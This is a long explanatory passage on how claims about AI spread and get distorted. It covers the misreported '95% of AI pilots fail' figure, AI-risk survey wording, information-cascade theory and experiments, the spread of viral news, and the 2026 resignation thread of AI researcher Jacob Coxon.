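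Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised a different objection, that questions framed in this way promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. Wording can change answers greatly. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The low answers came from people who had first seen the odds of rare events such as death by lightning.

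The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median, 5%, so it is less likely that worried researchers skewed the result by replying more often. Grace concedes that the answers do not show how much of the probability is for literal extinction and how much is for other disasters.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Before a public event at Harvard, the organizers asked their audience an adapted version of the 5% question, and the median answer was in the 40–60% range, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience had chosen to attend, so a headline about what "people surveyed at Harvard" think would be accurate but badly misleading.

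### "95% of AI pilots fail"

The 95% figure has a much weaker basis, and its authors were already using it inconsistently before any journalist saw it. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, published what they called preliminary findings from NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. They interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. Their main chart shows how many organizations got how far with two kinds of tool:

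| Kind of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail seems to count every organization except the 5% whose pilots succeeded. That would include the 80% that never piloted a custom tool. Of the 20% that did, a quarter succeeded. Rob Wiblin, who made a video about the study for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compared the headline to saying that 95% of Tinder users have failing marriages when most of them have never been on a date.

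Challapally and colleagues apply the same 5% figure to organizations with tools in their workflows, to pilots that extract "millions in value", and to custom tools that reach production. These are different quantities. For example, a company that succeeds with one of its six pilots is a successful organization with five failed pilots.

The study also defines success in more than one way. A note beside the chart counts a tool as successful if users or executives reported a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. The appendix requires deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable performance indicators. According to the appendix, the researchers measured the return after six months, which may be too short for complex systems.

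The summary also says that 95% of organizations are "getting zero return", which does not follow from the chart. An organization whose staff saved hours with ChatGPT would count toward the 95%. The interviewers asked whether companies had observed a measurable return, so a tally of the answers may exist. But Kevin Werbach of the Wharton business school, cited in LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025), pointed out that the report does not explain how it reached the figure.

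The sample also leaves a lot of room for error. If the 5% comes from the interviews, it represents two or three organizations. Even in a random sample, three out of 52 would be consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 16%. This sample was not random, and the study acknowledges that companies willing to discuss their AI problems may differ from those that declined.

The claim reached the public through *Fortune*, which published three versions in four days. On August 18, Estrada (2025) wrote in *MIT report* that 95% of generative-AI pilots at companies were failing, and described success as "rapid revenue acceleration", which is not how the original report defines it. The next day, Fortune (2025) reported that 95% of organizations saw no effect on profit and loss from formal AI investments, which is close to the original report's summary. On August 21, Kahn (2025) reported in *An MIT report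 that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* that the finding had driven down technology shares.

Estrada also gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees, about two to three times the numbers in the report. It is unclear where those figures came from, but NotLtd's *MIT report* repeats both, so it was almost certainly based on Estrada's article. Many writers had little choice but to rely on secondhand accounts. According to Wiblin, when the story went viral, the link to the study led to a form for requesting a copy.

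Later versions of the claim moved further from the source. *Inc.* ran the headline "MIT Reveals That 95 Percent of AI Pilots Fail", one of several collected in Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025). The software company SAS turned the finding into a forecast, writing in *Dodge the collision of lofty AI vision and failed integration* that the report "estimates 95% of AI projects will fail". In 2026 UnHerd argued that businesses had tired of AI, citing an MIT study in which 95% of pilot projects had no positive return on investment.

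The MIT name probably gave the report much of its credibility. Wiblin admits that it made him picture a peer-reviewed paper by specialists in business research. Its four authors were instead an MIT professor, a postdoctoral fellow, a Microsoft product manager and a startup founder, all working on AI agents. They concluded that companies needed AI that remembers and adapts, and recommended buying it from outside. That conflict of interest is a good reason to read the report carefully, but it is not why the arithmetic is wrong.

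Wiblin's correction also goes too far. He suggests that a better headline would be that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit", but the quarter is a share of organizations, and a tool could qualify by raising productivity without making a profit.

Misattributed claims are sometimes true, and this one may be. Most companies' AI pilots in early 2025 may well have had no visible effect on profit, since new business software often takes years to pay off. The NANDA report is too weak to settle the question.

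### Quotations without a source

Quotations are easier to misattribute than statistics because they need no data. James Lewis's CSIS essay on AI and rumors of doom opens with the line "If 50 million people say a foolish thing, it is still a foolish thing." It credits the line to the French novelist Anatole France, with a note that it is "widely attributed" to him. The essay gives no book, speech or date, nor the French original that a genuine quotation from him should have. Somerset Maugham published a similar remark about forty million people in *A Writer's Notebook* in 1949, 25 years after Anatole France died.

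None of this proves that France never said it. The accurate description is "attributed to Anatole France, source unknown". Lewis's wording was close to this, but "widely" adds nothing, because the number of people who repeat a claim is not evidence for it. The quotation itself makes that point. People have also credited an unsourced line to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is alive and could deny it.

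A made-up reference is harder to spot because it looks like a source. *From existence checking to semantic auditing*, a 2026 article, discusses citations to academic works that do not exist. Its title distinguishes checking whether a source exists from checking whether it supports the claim. The MIT report exists, but it does not support the claim it is cited for.

### Tracing a claim

Most claims about AI take only a few minutes to trace to their source. It takes five steps to trace the statement in a January article by IT Brew (2024) that "experts only offered an average estimate of 5%" for the chance that AI causes human extinction.

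1. Copy the claim exactly, including the number and what it is a percentage of. Here it is an average of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction.
2. Follow the references back until you reach the people who did the counting. IT Brew names AI Impacts and a survey of 2,778 researchers, which leads to Grace and colleagues.
3. Find the number in the original and read the question or definition beside it. The 5% is the median. The mean, which is what most readers understand by "average", was 16.2%. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, and 1,321 people answered it.
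4. Rewrite the claim so that the original supports it. At least half of the 1,321 AI researchers who answered this question in 2023 put the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more.
5. Look for other evidence on whether the claim is true. The rewritten sentence accurately reports what researchers answered, but Grace and colleagues warn that AI experts have no special skill at forecasting, so the actual risk could be far from 5% in either direction.

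## How can a crowd settle on a belief few people have examined?

Tracing the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail to its source takes a few minutes. But a manager who has seen *Fortune*, *Inc.* and a large software company repeat it may reasonably not bother, since one of them has probably checked. If everyone reasons this way, a crowd can come to agree on a claim that hardly anyone has examined. Two papers published in 1992 showed how this can happen even when everyone is perfectly rational.

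Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes 100 people choosing between two neighboring restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better, and each person also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favor B. But the one person with a tip for A arrives first and goes in. The next person works out that the first had a tip for A, which cancels her own tip for B, so she relies on the 51% and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 end up in A, although the tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

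Nobody in the queue reasoned badly, but the second person's choice harmed everyone behind her because it hid her tip. If people had known that she always followed her own tip, the third person would have seen her go to B and gone there too, and so would everyone else.

### A worked example

In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and set aside their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this pattern in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* and gave a version of it that is easier to calculate.

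Suppose a claim about AI is as likely to be true as false, and people give public verdicts on it one at a time. Each person has some private evidence, which economists call a signal, that points the right way 70% of the time. Everyone can see the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin. In this example, the claim is true.

Ann goes first and has only her own signal, so she endorses the claim with probability 0.7. Bob can infer her signal from her verdict. If his signal agrees with hers, he gives the same verdict, and if it disagrees, the two cancel and he tosses the coin. The possible results are:

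- Both endorse the claim: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595.
- Both reject it: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195.
- They disagree: 1 − 0.595 − 0.195 = 0.21.

Carol is third. If Ann and Bob both endorsed the claim, their endorsements favor it by about 3 to 1, because the probability of two endorsements is 0.595 if the claim is true and 0.195 if it is false. A private signal against the claim favors its being false by only 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. Carol should therefore endorse the claim even if her own signal is against it, though she would then be only 57% confident in it.

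At this point copying is rational, and the cascade has begun. Dan, who comes next, knows that Carol would have endorsed the claim whatever her signal, so he learns nothing from her endorsement. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him, which means that even a million endorsements would provide no more evidence than Ann's and Bob's.

If Ann and Bob disagree, Carol can tell that their signals pointed in opposite directions, so she decides as if she were first. The probability that no cascade has begun is 0.21 after two people and about 1 in 2,500 after ten. Nearly every crowd eventually ends up in a cascade, and the chance that it is the wrong one is 0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%.

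| Who decides | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|
| One person using only their own signal | 30% |
| A large crowd in a cascade | 25% |
| A majority vote of 3 people who decide separately | 22% |
| A majority vote of 11 people who decide separately | 8% |

A million people in a cascade are wrong more often than three people who write down their opinions before they talk to each other.

The 25% error rate depends partly on the assumption that people with balanced evidence flip a coin. If they follow their own signal instead, others can always infer Bob's signal from his verdict, and a cascade starts only when two signals actually agree. The crowd is then wrong about 16% of the time, which is still twice the error rate of the 11 voters.

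The crowd does badly because people see each other's conclusions without the evidence behind them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares this with a crowd whose members can see each other's evidence, which keeps accumulating until people eventually settle on the right answer. A share count is closer to a list of conclusions, while a post explaining how someone checked a claim adds evidence.

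The same survey shows that a slightly better-informed leader can make a crowd worse. Suppose everyone knows that Ann's signal is right 71% of the time and everybody else's 70%. Bob should now defer to Ann even when his signal disagrees, and so should everyone after him, so the crowd is wrong 29% of the time instead of 25%. A much better-informed leader, with a signal right 90% of the time, would improve the crowd's verdict. To guard against too much deference, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, so that junior judges gave their opinions before they heard their elders'. News tends to work the other way around, since reporters go first to whoever seems best placed to know, as they did with Colonel Hamilton's drone.

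### Why a small disclosure can break a cascade

Everyone in a cascade is close to changing their mind. The millionth person whose own signal is against the claim is still only 57% confident in endorsing it, as Carol was. Suppose someone now publishes a report against the claim, and such reports are right just 58% of the time. Although the report is less reliable than any one person's private signal, it is enough to make the next person follow their own signal again, endorsing the claim if the signal favors it and rejecting it otherwise. A new cascade may then form in either direction.

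If people conform because others punish dissent, or because they like to fit in, a larger crowd should be harder to move, but the number of people in an information cascade makes no difference to its strength. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore argued in 1992 that research into the effects of smoking is still worth doing even though millions of people already smoke.

They also simulated how much repeated disclosures help. When each person's signal is right 75% of the time and there is no public information, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one public disclosure per thousand people, each as reliable as a single person's signal, and to 98% with an average of ten.

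Releasing public evidence helps less reliably before a cascade has started, because weak public evidence can lead the first people to ignore their own. Early reports that oat bran lowered cholesterol set off a fad, and a contradictory study ended it. A later study suggested that oat bran was moderately effective after all.

A few stubborn people can also help a crowd abandon a wrong belief. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, added people who ignore everyone else and act only on their own signal. The others know how common these people are but not who they are. When the crowd is wrong, the stubborn people dissent more often than when it is right, and the others eventually notice. By the paper's formula, if signals are right 70% of the time, roughly 280 stubborn people among the first million would be close to the best number, provided that most of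 them come early. The mathematics assumes that everyone else can judge exactly how much dissent to expect, which real crowds cannot do.

### Laboratory tests

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) tested the model in the laboratory. Six participants had to guess which of two urns was in use. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held the reverse. Each participant privately drew a ball, put it back and then guessed aloud, earning $2 if correct. Cascades formed, but people copied less than the theory implies. In *Fragility of information cascades*, Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2009) calculated that when participants should have gone against their own draw, they did so about 70% of the time. The rate rose from 64% after two identical guesses to 80% after five.

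Six people are too few to show what happens to a cascade over time. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran the same game with sequences of 20 and 40 students. Only 17 of the 206 shorter sequences and 8 of the 116 longer ones settled into one cascade and stayed there, though the basic theory predicts that nearly all would. In the rest, cascades collapsed and often formed again. Of the people who broke a cascade, 84% held a signal that contradicted it, so the others could learn something from a break. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct more than 21% of the time, while fewer than 6% of broken correct cascades were followed by wrong ones. Groups therefore tended to move toward the correct choice, but slowly, because most broken cascades formed again on the same choice.

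These experiments used weak signals, which were right 56% or 67% of the time. In one extra session with signals that were right 75% of the time, 28 of 30 sequences settled into a single lasting cascade.

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 such experiments to measure how much people trust themselves over others. A rational player contradicts their own signal as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right. The average player did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, players usually did not do it.

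*Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012) confirmed the bias but found it smaller. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the players' signals from the results, although the experimenters had set it themselves and told the players what it was. With the true values, and a slightly different set of 30,683 decisions, people followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. The odds needed to change a typical player's mind fell to about 1.6 to 1. Players also lost little by not following others more often, earning 87% of what they could have earned in those cases.

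Either figure changes the worked example. Carol should copy Ann and Bob even though the odds against her own signal are only about 1.3 to 1, but a typical laboratory player would refuse. If Carol refused too, her verdict would reveal her signal to Dan. Cascades among real people should therefore start later than in the model and rest on more evidence.

The experiments suggest that cascades are less fragile than the theory implies. Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues let a second group of participants, whose signals were right 80% of the time, watch the guesses of a group whose signals were right 67% of the time. The better-informed participants should always have followed their own signals. But when their signals contradicted a cascade, they broke it only a third of the time, and only 15% of the time after five or more identical guesses. Participants also became more confident as the run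 of identical guesses grew, although in the theory, guesses made after a cascade starts add no evidence.

This confidence is partly justified. The experiments show that some people in a crowd follow their own signals, so a long run without a dissenter is better evidence than a short one. But this inference fails when the people in the run have no signals of their own. Participants in these games always have one, but most people who repeat a story about a drone or a bargaining chatbot have no evidence of their own that could lead them to dissent. Banerjee's full model includes such people, and they copy someone who seems to know.

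### Songs with a head start

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, tested social influence on a much larger scale. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to and download unknown songs. Some saw only the songs. The researchers divided the others among eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

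Although the worlds began identically, different songs became hits in them. Popular songs were also more popular, and unpopular ones less so, in the worlds where people could see download counts than among people who chose alone. Quality, measured by what people downloaded when they chose alone, still had some effect. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success.

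In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts deceived participants by reversing the popularity ranking partway through, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real as new participants downloaded the songs that appeared popular. The very best songs eventually recovered, but people downloaded fewer songs overall.

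Music Lab is good evidence that chance early events can decide which of several similar items succeeds. It is weaker evidence for information cascades, because a participant may download a popular song because she infers that it is good, because she wants to know what others are listening to, or because it is at the top of the page. There is also no fact about which song is best, whereas there is a fact about whether the Air Force ran a simulation. Still, the result suggests why even someone who knew everything about the Facebook chatbot story in June 2017 might have been unable to predict that it would be the one to take off.

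### Hidden opinions and repeated warnings

Crowds can also shift suddenly without anyone learning anything about the subject. The economist Timur Kuran studied people who hide what they think because they would lose friends, work or freedom if they said it. A preference cascade occurs when some of them speak up, and others see that they are not alone and speak up too, which prompts still more people to do the same.

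Kuran's example was the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989, which *Now Out of Never* (1991) explains with simple arithmetic. Ten people all dislike the government, and each will protest once enough others do. One will protest alone. Two more will join if 20% of the group is protesting, and the rest need 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%. Only the first person protests, since one in ten is not enough for anyone else. But if one of the people who needed 20% has a bad day and now needs only 10%, she joins, which makes 20%. That brings in the next person, which makes 30%, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. If the third person had needed 30% instead of 20%, the protest would have stopped at two.

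So a small difference in private feeling decides whether there is a revolution, and nobody can see that difference beforehand because people hide their feelings. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year earlier, and 76% said it had completely surprised them.

In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues cited the same events as an example of the fragile mass behavior that their model explains. The two accounts differ over what people learned from the crowd. In an information cascade they learn, for example, that the government is bad, while in a preference cascade they already thought so and learn that it has become safer to say it. Some have called the response to Jacob Coxon's resignation post a preference cascade, but the term fits only if many people already shared his fears and had kept quiet about them.

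In an availability cascade, each mention of a risk makes it seem more probable, which leads to more mentions. This happens because people tend to judge something likely if they can easily think of examples. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argued in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* that social pressure strengthens the effect, because people who doubt the danger may keep silent to avoid looking callous. Their account therefore combines a cascade of information with one of reputation. They called activists who try to start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs."

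One of their examples is Love Canal, an old chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York, that began to leak in the late 1970s. According to Quillette's *How Availability Cascades Are Shaping Our Politics* (2020), officials monitored the chemicals and found the leaks too small to harm anyone's health. Residents campaigned, the national press took up the story, and the government moved hundreds of families away. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up toxic sites.

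People still dispute how much harm the dump did, and the label does not settle the matter. Kuran and Sunstein accepted that such campaigns can do good as well as harm. A danger that people talk about constantly may be real, and they may have worried about it too little before the campaign.

### How stories spread online

Researchers who study social media use "cascade" differently, to mean any tree of shares that grows from one post, whatever the sharers knew or believed. A tree of a thousand reposts may contain an information cascade, but it could also come from a thousand people who each read the article and agreed with it.

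In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Sharad Goel, Ashton Anderson and colleagues (2016) measured the shape of a tree of reposts by the average number of steps between any two people in it. If 100 people all repost one celebrity directly, the average is just under 2. If the same 100 people form a single chain, each reposting the one before, the average is 34. In about a billion cases of news stories, videos, pictures and petitions spreading on Twitter, they found nearly every shape between these extremes. The average was usually low, however, and did not rise much with the size of the tree. How popular something became depended largely on the size of its biggest single broadcast.

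Most popular posts do not spread from person to person like a disease, despite the word "viral." The view count of Shumer's essay could have come from a long chain of recommendations or from a few accounts with enormous followings. The difference matters for the theory because people who all hear from the same large account have no earlier verdicts to copy except that account's.

*The spread of true and false news online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, examined how stories investigated by six fact-checking organizations spread on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. The data covered about 126,000 cascades, each a tweet and its retweets, spread by some 3 million people. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones and passed through longer chains of retweets. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people and rarely reached more than 1,000,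 whereas the top 1% of false ones reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The pattern held after the researchers removed automated accounts, which spread true and false news at about the same rate, so human choices seem to explain the difference. The false stories were more novel, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

The finding concerns contested stories. Fact-checkers rarely investigate reports that nobody doubts, so the study does not show that false news spreads faster than ordinary accurate news. To check for selection bias, the researchers also analyzed a smaller set of stories that students had verified by hand. The results were similar, but these stories were also rumors.

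Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander (2021) found a problem with the comparison of shapes. Large trees tend to be deeper and wider than small ones, whether the story is true or false. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, they compared false stories with true stories that had reached the same number of people, and almost all the differences in shape and speed disappeared. False stories did grow larger, so the central result holds. But they seem to spread in the same way as true ones, with a somewhat higher chance that each person who sees them will pass them on.

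The same method, matching by size, left real differences between videos, pictures, news and petitions. All of these data come from Twitter before 2018, and none of the three studies examined stories about AI separately.

### Recognizing a cascade in stories about AI

When technology shares fell after the MIT report, investors may have sold because they saw others selling and assumed the sellers knew something, which would be an information cascade. Or they may each have read the same article that morning and reached the same conclusion. Prices would fall in either case, so the drop doesn't show which happened. Most viral stories about AI have the same ambiguity, because much of the public hears about them from the same few sources within a day or two.

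In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues listed the conditions they looked for when choosing real examples of cascades. People should decide one after another, have some information of their own, and respond more to what others do than to what others tell them. No penalty for dissent should be enough to explain the agreement by itself. If these conditions hold, a cascade has recognizable effects: the outcome has little to do with merit, a small piece of news can reverse it, and some people act against their own evidence.

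What each person privately knew is the hardest thing to observe and the most important. Goeree and colleagues pointed out that an outsider who cannot see people's private signals can reconcile almost any sequence of choices with the basic theory of information cascades. Experimenters know what each participant drew from the urn, but nobody has an equivalent record for the people who shared Rosie's story.

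The links between Indian outlets that ran the Facebook chatbot story show who copied whom, which observers usually cannot establish. They do not show that any of these editors set aside evidence of their own, and most probably had none. The editors at The Hindu who rejected the story behaved like the stubborn people in Peres and colleagues' model, but other newspapers could not see their refusal. Because decisions not to run a story leave no public trace, the visible record overrepresents endorsements.

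The drone story is a weaker candidate, because most outlets worked from the same conference report and had no need to copy one another.

Platforms tend to show people posts that others have already shared, so early popularity brings a post more readers even if none of them treats popularity as evidence. The post's numbers then grow as they would in a cascade. To distinguish this from a cascade, researchers would need to know which posts each person saw, in what order and with what counts attached, and only the platforms have that information.

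A researcher could test whether repetition of the 95% claim changes the advice of managers who have run their own AI pilots. The researcher would first record how each manager's pilots turned out, then show one group the claim alone and another the claim with a long list of companies and publications that repeat it. Each manager would then advise a colleague on whether to start a pilot. If seeing the list made managers with successful pilots more likely to advise against one, they would be setting aside their own evidence because of what others had said. A third group could see the list with a note that every publication on it relied on the same report. If the list then had much less effect, the managers had been treating repetition as independent confirmation.

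## Who spreads stories about AI, and why do some reach millions?

A story about AI can keep growing as people copy it, but someone has to start it. People who work on AI agents produced the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail, *Fortune* reported it, and a software company passed it on to its readers. Each stood to gain an audience or customers whether or not the number was right.

### Suppliers and their incentives

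AI companies are the most obvious source of stories about AI. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examines how ChatGPT and its rivals became a sensation. It draws on the websites of six chatbots, including earlier versions recovered from the Internet Archive; blog posts, interviews and posts on X by prominent technology figures; and *New York Times* articles published between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and August 2024.

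Bareis identified four elements in the story these sources told. Companies presented chatbots, which predict text, as sources of knowledge. Eerie conversations with the chatbots alarmed people. The rivalry between the big technology companies became a spectacle, and prominent figures described the future as either an apocalypse or a near-religious calling. No company could have done this alone; journalists and users kept spreading the story, and Bareis calls the audience a collaborator. In this account, people who start hype are more often indifferent to the truth than lying.

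The study describes the story better than it explains why the story succeeded. Bareis defines hype as exaggerated and implausible, so calling a claim hype already presumes that it is exaggerated. The study also covers only one newspaper and doesn't compare ChatGPT with a product that companies promoted just as hard but the public ignored. Unlike most promised technologies, ChatGPT was free to try on the day people heard of it. It had 100 million users by February 2023, and some of them presumably recommended it to friends because they found it useful.

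Companies and researchers can also inflate a claim through the words they choose. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* calls this "glosslighting". The speaker uses an everyday word in a narrow technical sense, so the public hears the everyday meaning and the speaker can retreat to the technical one if anyone objects. Speakers can do this without intending to mislead anyone. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* gives the example of a paper on getting language models to write out intermediate steps before answering. The text of that paper leaves open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'", but its title says, without quotation marks, that the method elicits reasoning. A critic still has to show that the model is not reasoning in the ordinary sense, because a technical definition does not by itself make the everyday meaning wrong.

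A company can build its public image on warnings as well as promises. In November 2025, Axios reported that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei was positioning himself as an "AI realist" while the brand team presented its chatbot, Claude, as the responsible choice. Axios also reported his forecast that about half of white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. When Amodei made that forecast to Axios six months earlier, it covered only entry-level white-collar jobs.

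People who leave AI companies have inside knowledge and usually lose something by sharing it. Most OpenAI employees can be fired at any time and would also lose large future payouts, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, and the company's channel for internal complaints runs through the legal team that would defend the company. These risks probably keep many worried employees quiet, and those who speak up may be unusually alarmed, unusually brave or already rich. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. Speaking out also has rewards. Coxon went from obscure researcher to famous critic "literally overnight", according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*.

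News outlets gain readers by covering a story, and again by reporting that it went viral. Fortune published at least four articles about Coxon's thread or its aftermath within six days. One was about why the thread had spread. Another, Fortune (2026), opened with "Another day, another doomsday AI post" and criticized such posts for leaving the public anxious and unsure what to do.

AI companies buy television commercials and pay online creators to recommend their products. In the United States creators have to disclose these payments, as MindStudio's *The Anthropic Whistleblower Post* points out, but newspaper articles by journalists on donor-funded fellowships carry no such label. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, says that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI risk, has paid for journalists' positions this way and that outlets do not always disclose it. MindStudio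 takes this claim from an online discussion that it does not identify.

Advocacy groups look for stories that support laws they already want. Public Citizen, a consumer group that has long criticized technology companies, cited Coxon's thread in its press release *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* as evidence that AI companies lack adequate safeguards. AI companies and their investors also fund political campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI laws. Leading the Future, which opposes candidates who favor strict AI laws, is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited money on American elections if it does not coordinate with the candidates. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.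 Voters who see the advertisements will usually see the committee's name but not the donors'.

### Does a warning advertise the product?

A company that says its technology might kill everyone is also saying that the technology is extremely powerful. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that this makes warnings good advertising, "intentional or not". He points out that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development because of "profound risks". The most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and a technology that could cause human extinction would fit that description. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," Serazio writes. Sam Altman made a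 version of this pitch in February 2023, when he called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most "hopeful, and scary" project in human history.

Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, as does nearly everyone who makes the argument carefully, because a warning can be both true and good for business. Critics often go from saying that warnings help sales to saying that companies issue them for that purpose, which is a much stronger claim.

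There is little evidence that warnings help sales. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs, including advertisements in which AI organizes a book club or helps a child write a fan letter. Companies that spend so much on reassurance do not seem to believe that fear wins over ordinary customers. It may work better on investors, who profit more directly from AI's power. But AI shares fell during the September panic, as Lennard (2026) acknowledges in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, while suggesting that the warnings suit the industry. Anthropic still completed the largest share offering on record in November, so the panic did not scare investors off for long, but this does not show whether they would have paid more or less without it.

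Unlike ordinary advertising, warnings also give legislators a reason to restrict the product. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon's thread by promising a bill to pause AI development. A marketing department that wanted to show off a model's power could publish test results instead.

Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote that the danger "is not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he had left Anthropic before he owned any of his shares outright, and so had nothing to gain by inflating its value. That is a good answer regarding Anthropic, but he still holds shares in OpenAI, whose technology he also called dangerous. If warnings raise the value of AI companies, his may have raised the value of those shares. Profit seems an unlikely motive for someone who accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, but his reply does not rule it out.

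Natasha Lennard argues in The Intercept that, whether or not AI executives are sincere, talk of extinction lets them avoid questions about harm that AI is already doing, for example through data centers and military use. But she also describes bans on AI in classrooms and growing opposition to data centers at the time of the warnings, which suggests that the distraction was not working very well. Resentment of AI's present harms may also make people more willing to believe in a distant danger.

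None of this settles whether AI could cause human extinction. Nobody seems to have tested whether hearing such warnings makes people more likely to buy AI products, though a company with millions of customers could test this quite easily.

### Jacob Coxon's thread

On September 8, 2026, at about 5 p.m. in California, Coxon, who was 27, posted seven linked messages on X. He announced that he had resigned that day and had spent three years "at both OpenAI and Anthropic" researching pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from enormous amounts of text. He called both companies irresponsible and wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

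He also predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives "express fear privately" but choose their words in the press "to sound sensible". He thought Anthropic understood the danger but was racing to get there first because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He wrote that a private company should not make such a decision alone, and that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving AI models. Most of this comes from *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account of the episode.

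The thread was more measured than its most quoted lines. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure on the people doing it, but did not call it fake. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what a race would eventually make it do.

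Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people want), replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account. Benton called it "broadly accurate".

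Hubinger's reply did not confirm everything Coxon said. Coxon's "end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Hubinger was also giving his personal estimate, which does not show that most people in the company share it. paddo's text quotes him correctly, but the post's summary says he "put extinction at over 10% this decade", which shortens his forecast by about six years.

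Reports of the thread's reach vary mainly because the counter was still running:

| Date | Views | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight, September 8–9 | Nearly 76 million | Deadline, cited by ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* |
| September 9 | Over 115 million | Axios |
| September 10 | Over 150 million | Fortune |
| September 13 | 169 million | paddo |

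The first post received nearly 90% of its five-day total views within about two days. The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times.

Earlier posts by other insiders drew much smaller audiences than Coxon's. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his post had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". His post had about 1 million views and 5,000 reposts after 48 hours. Coxon's post had about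 150 times as many views as Sharma's at roughly the same age.

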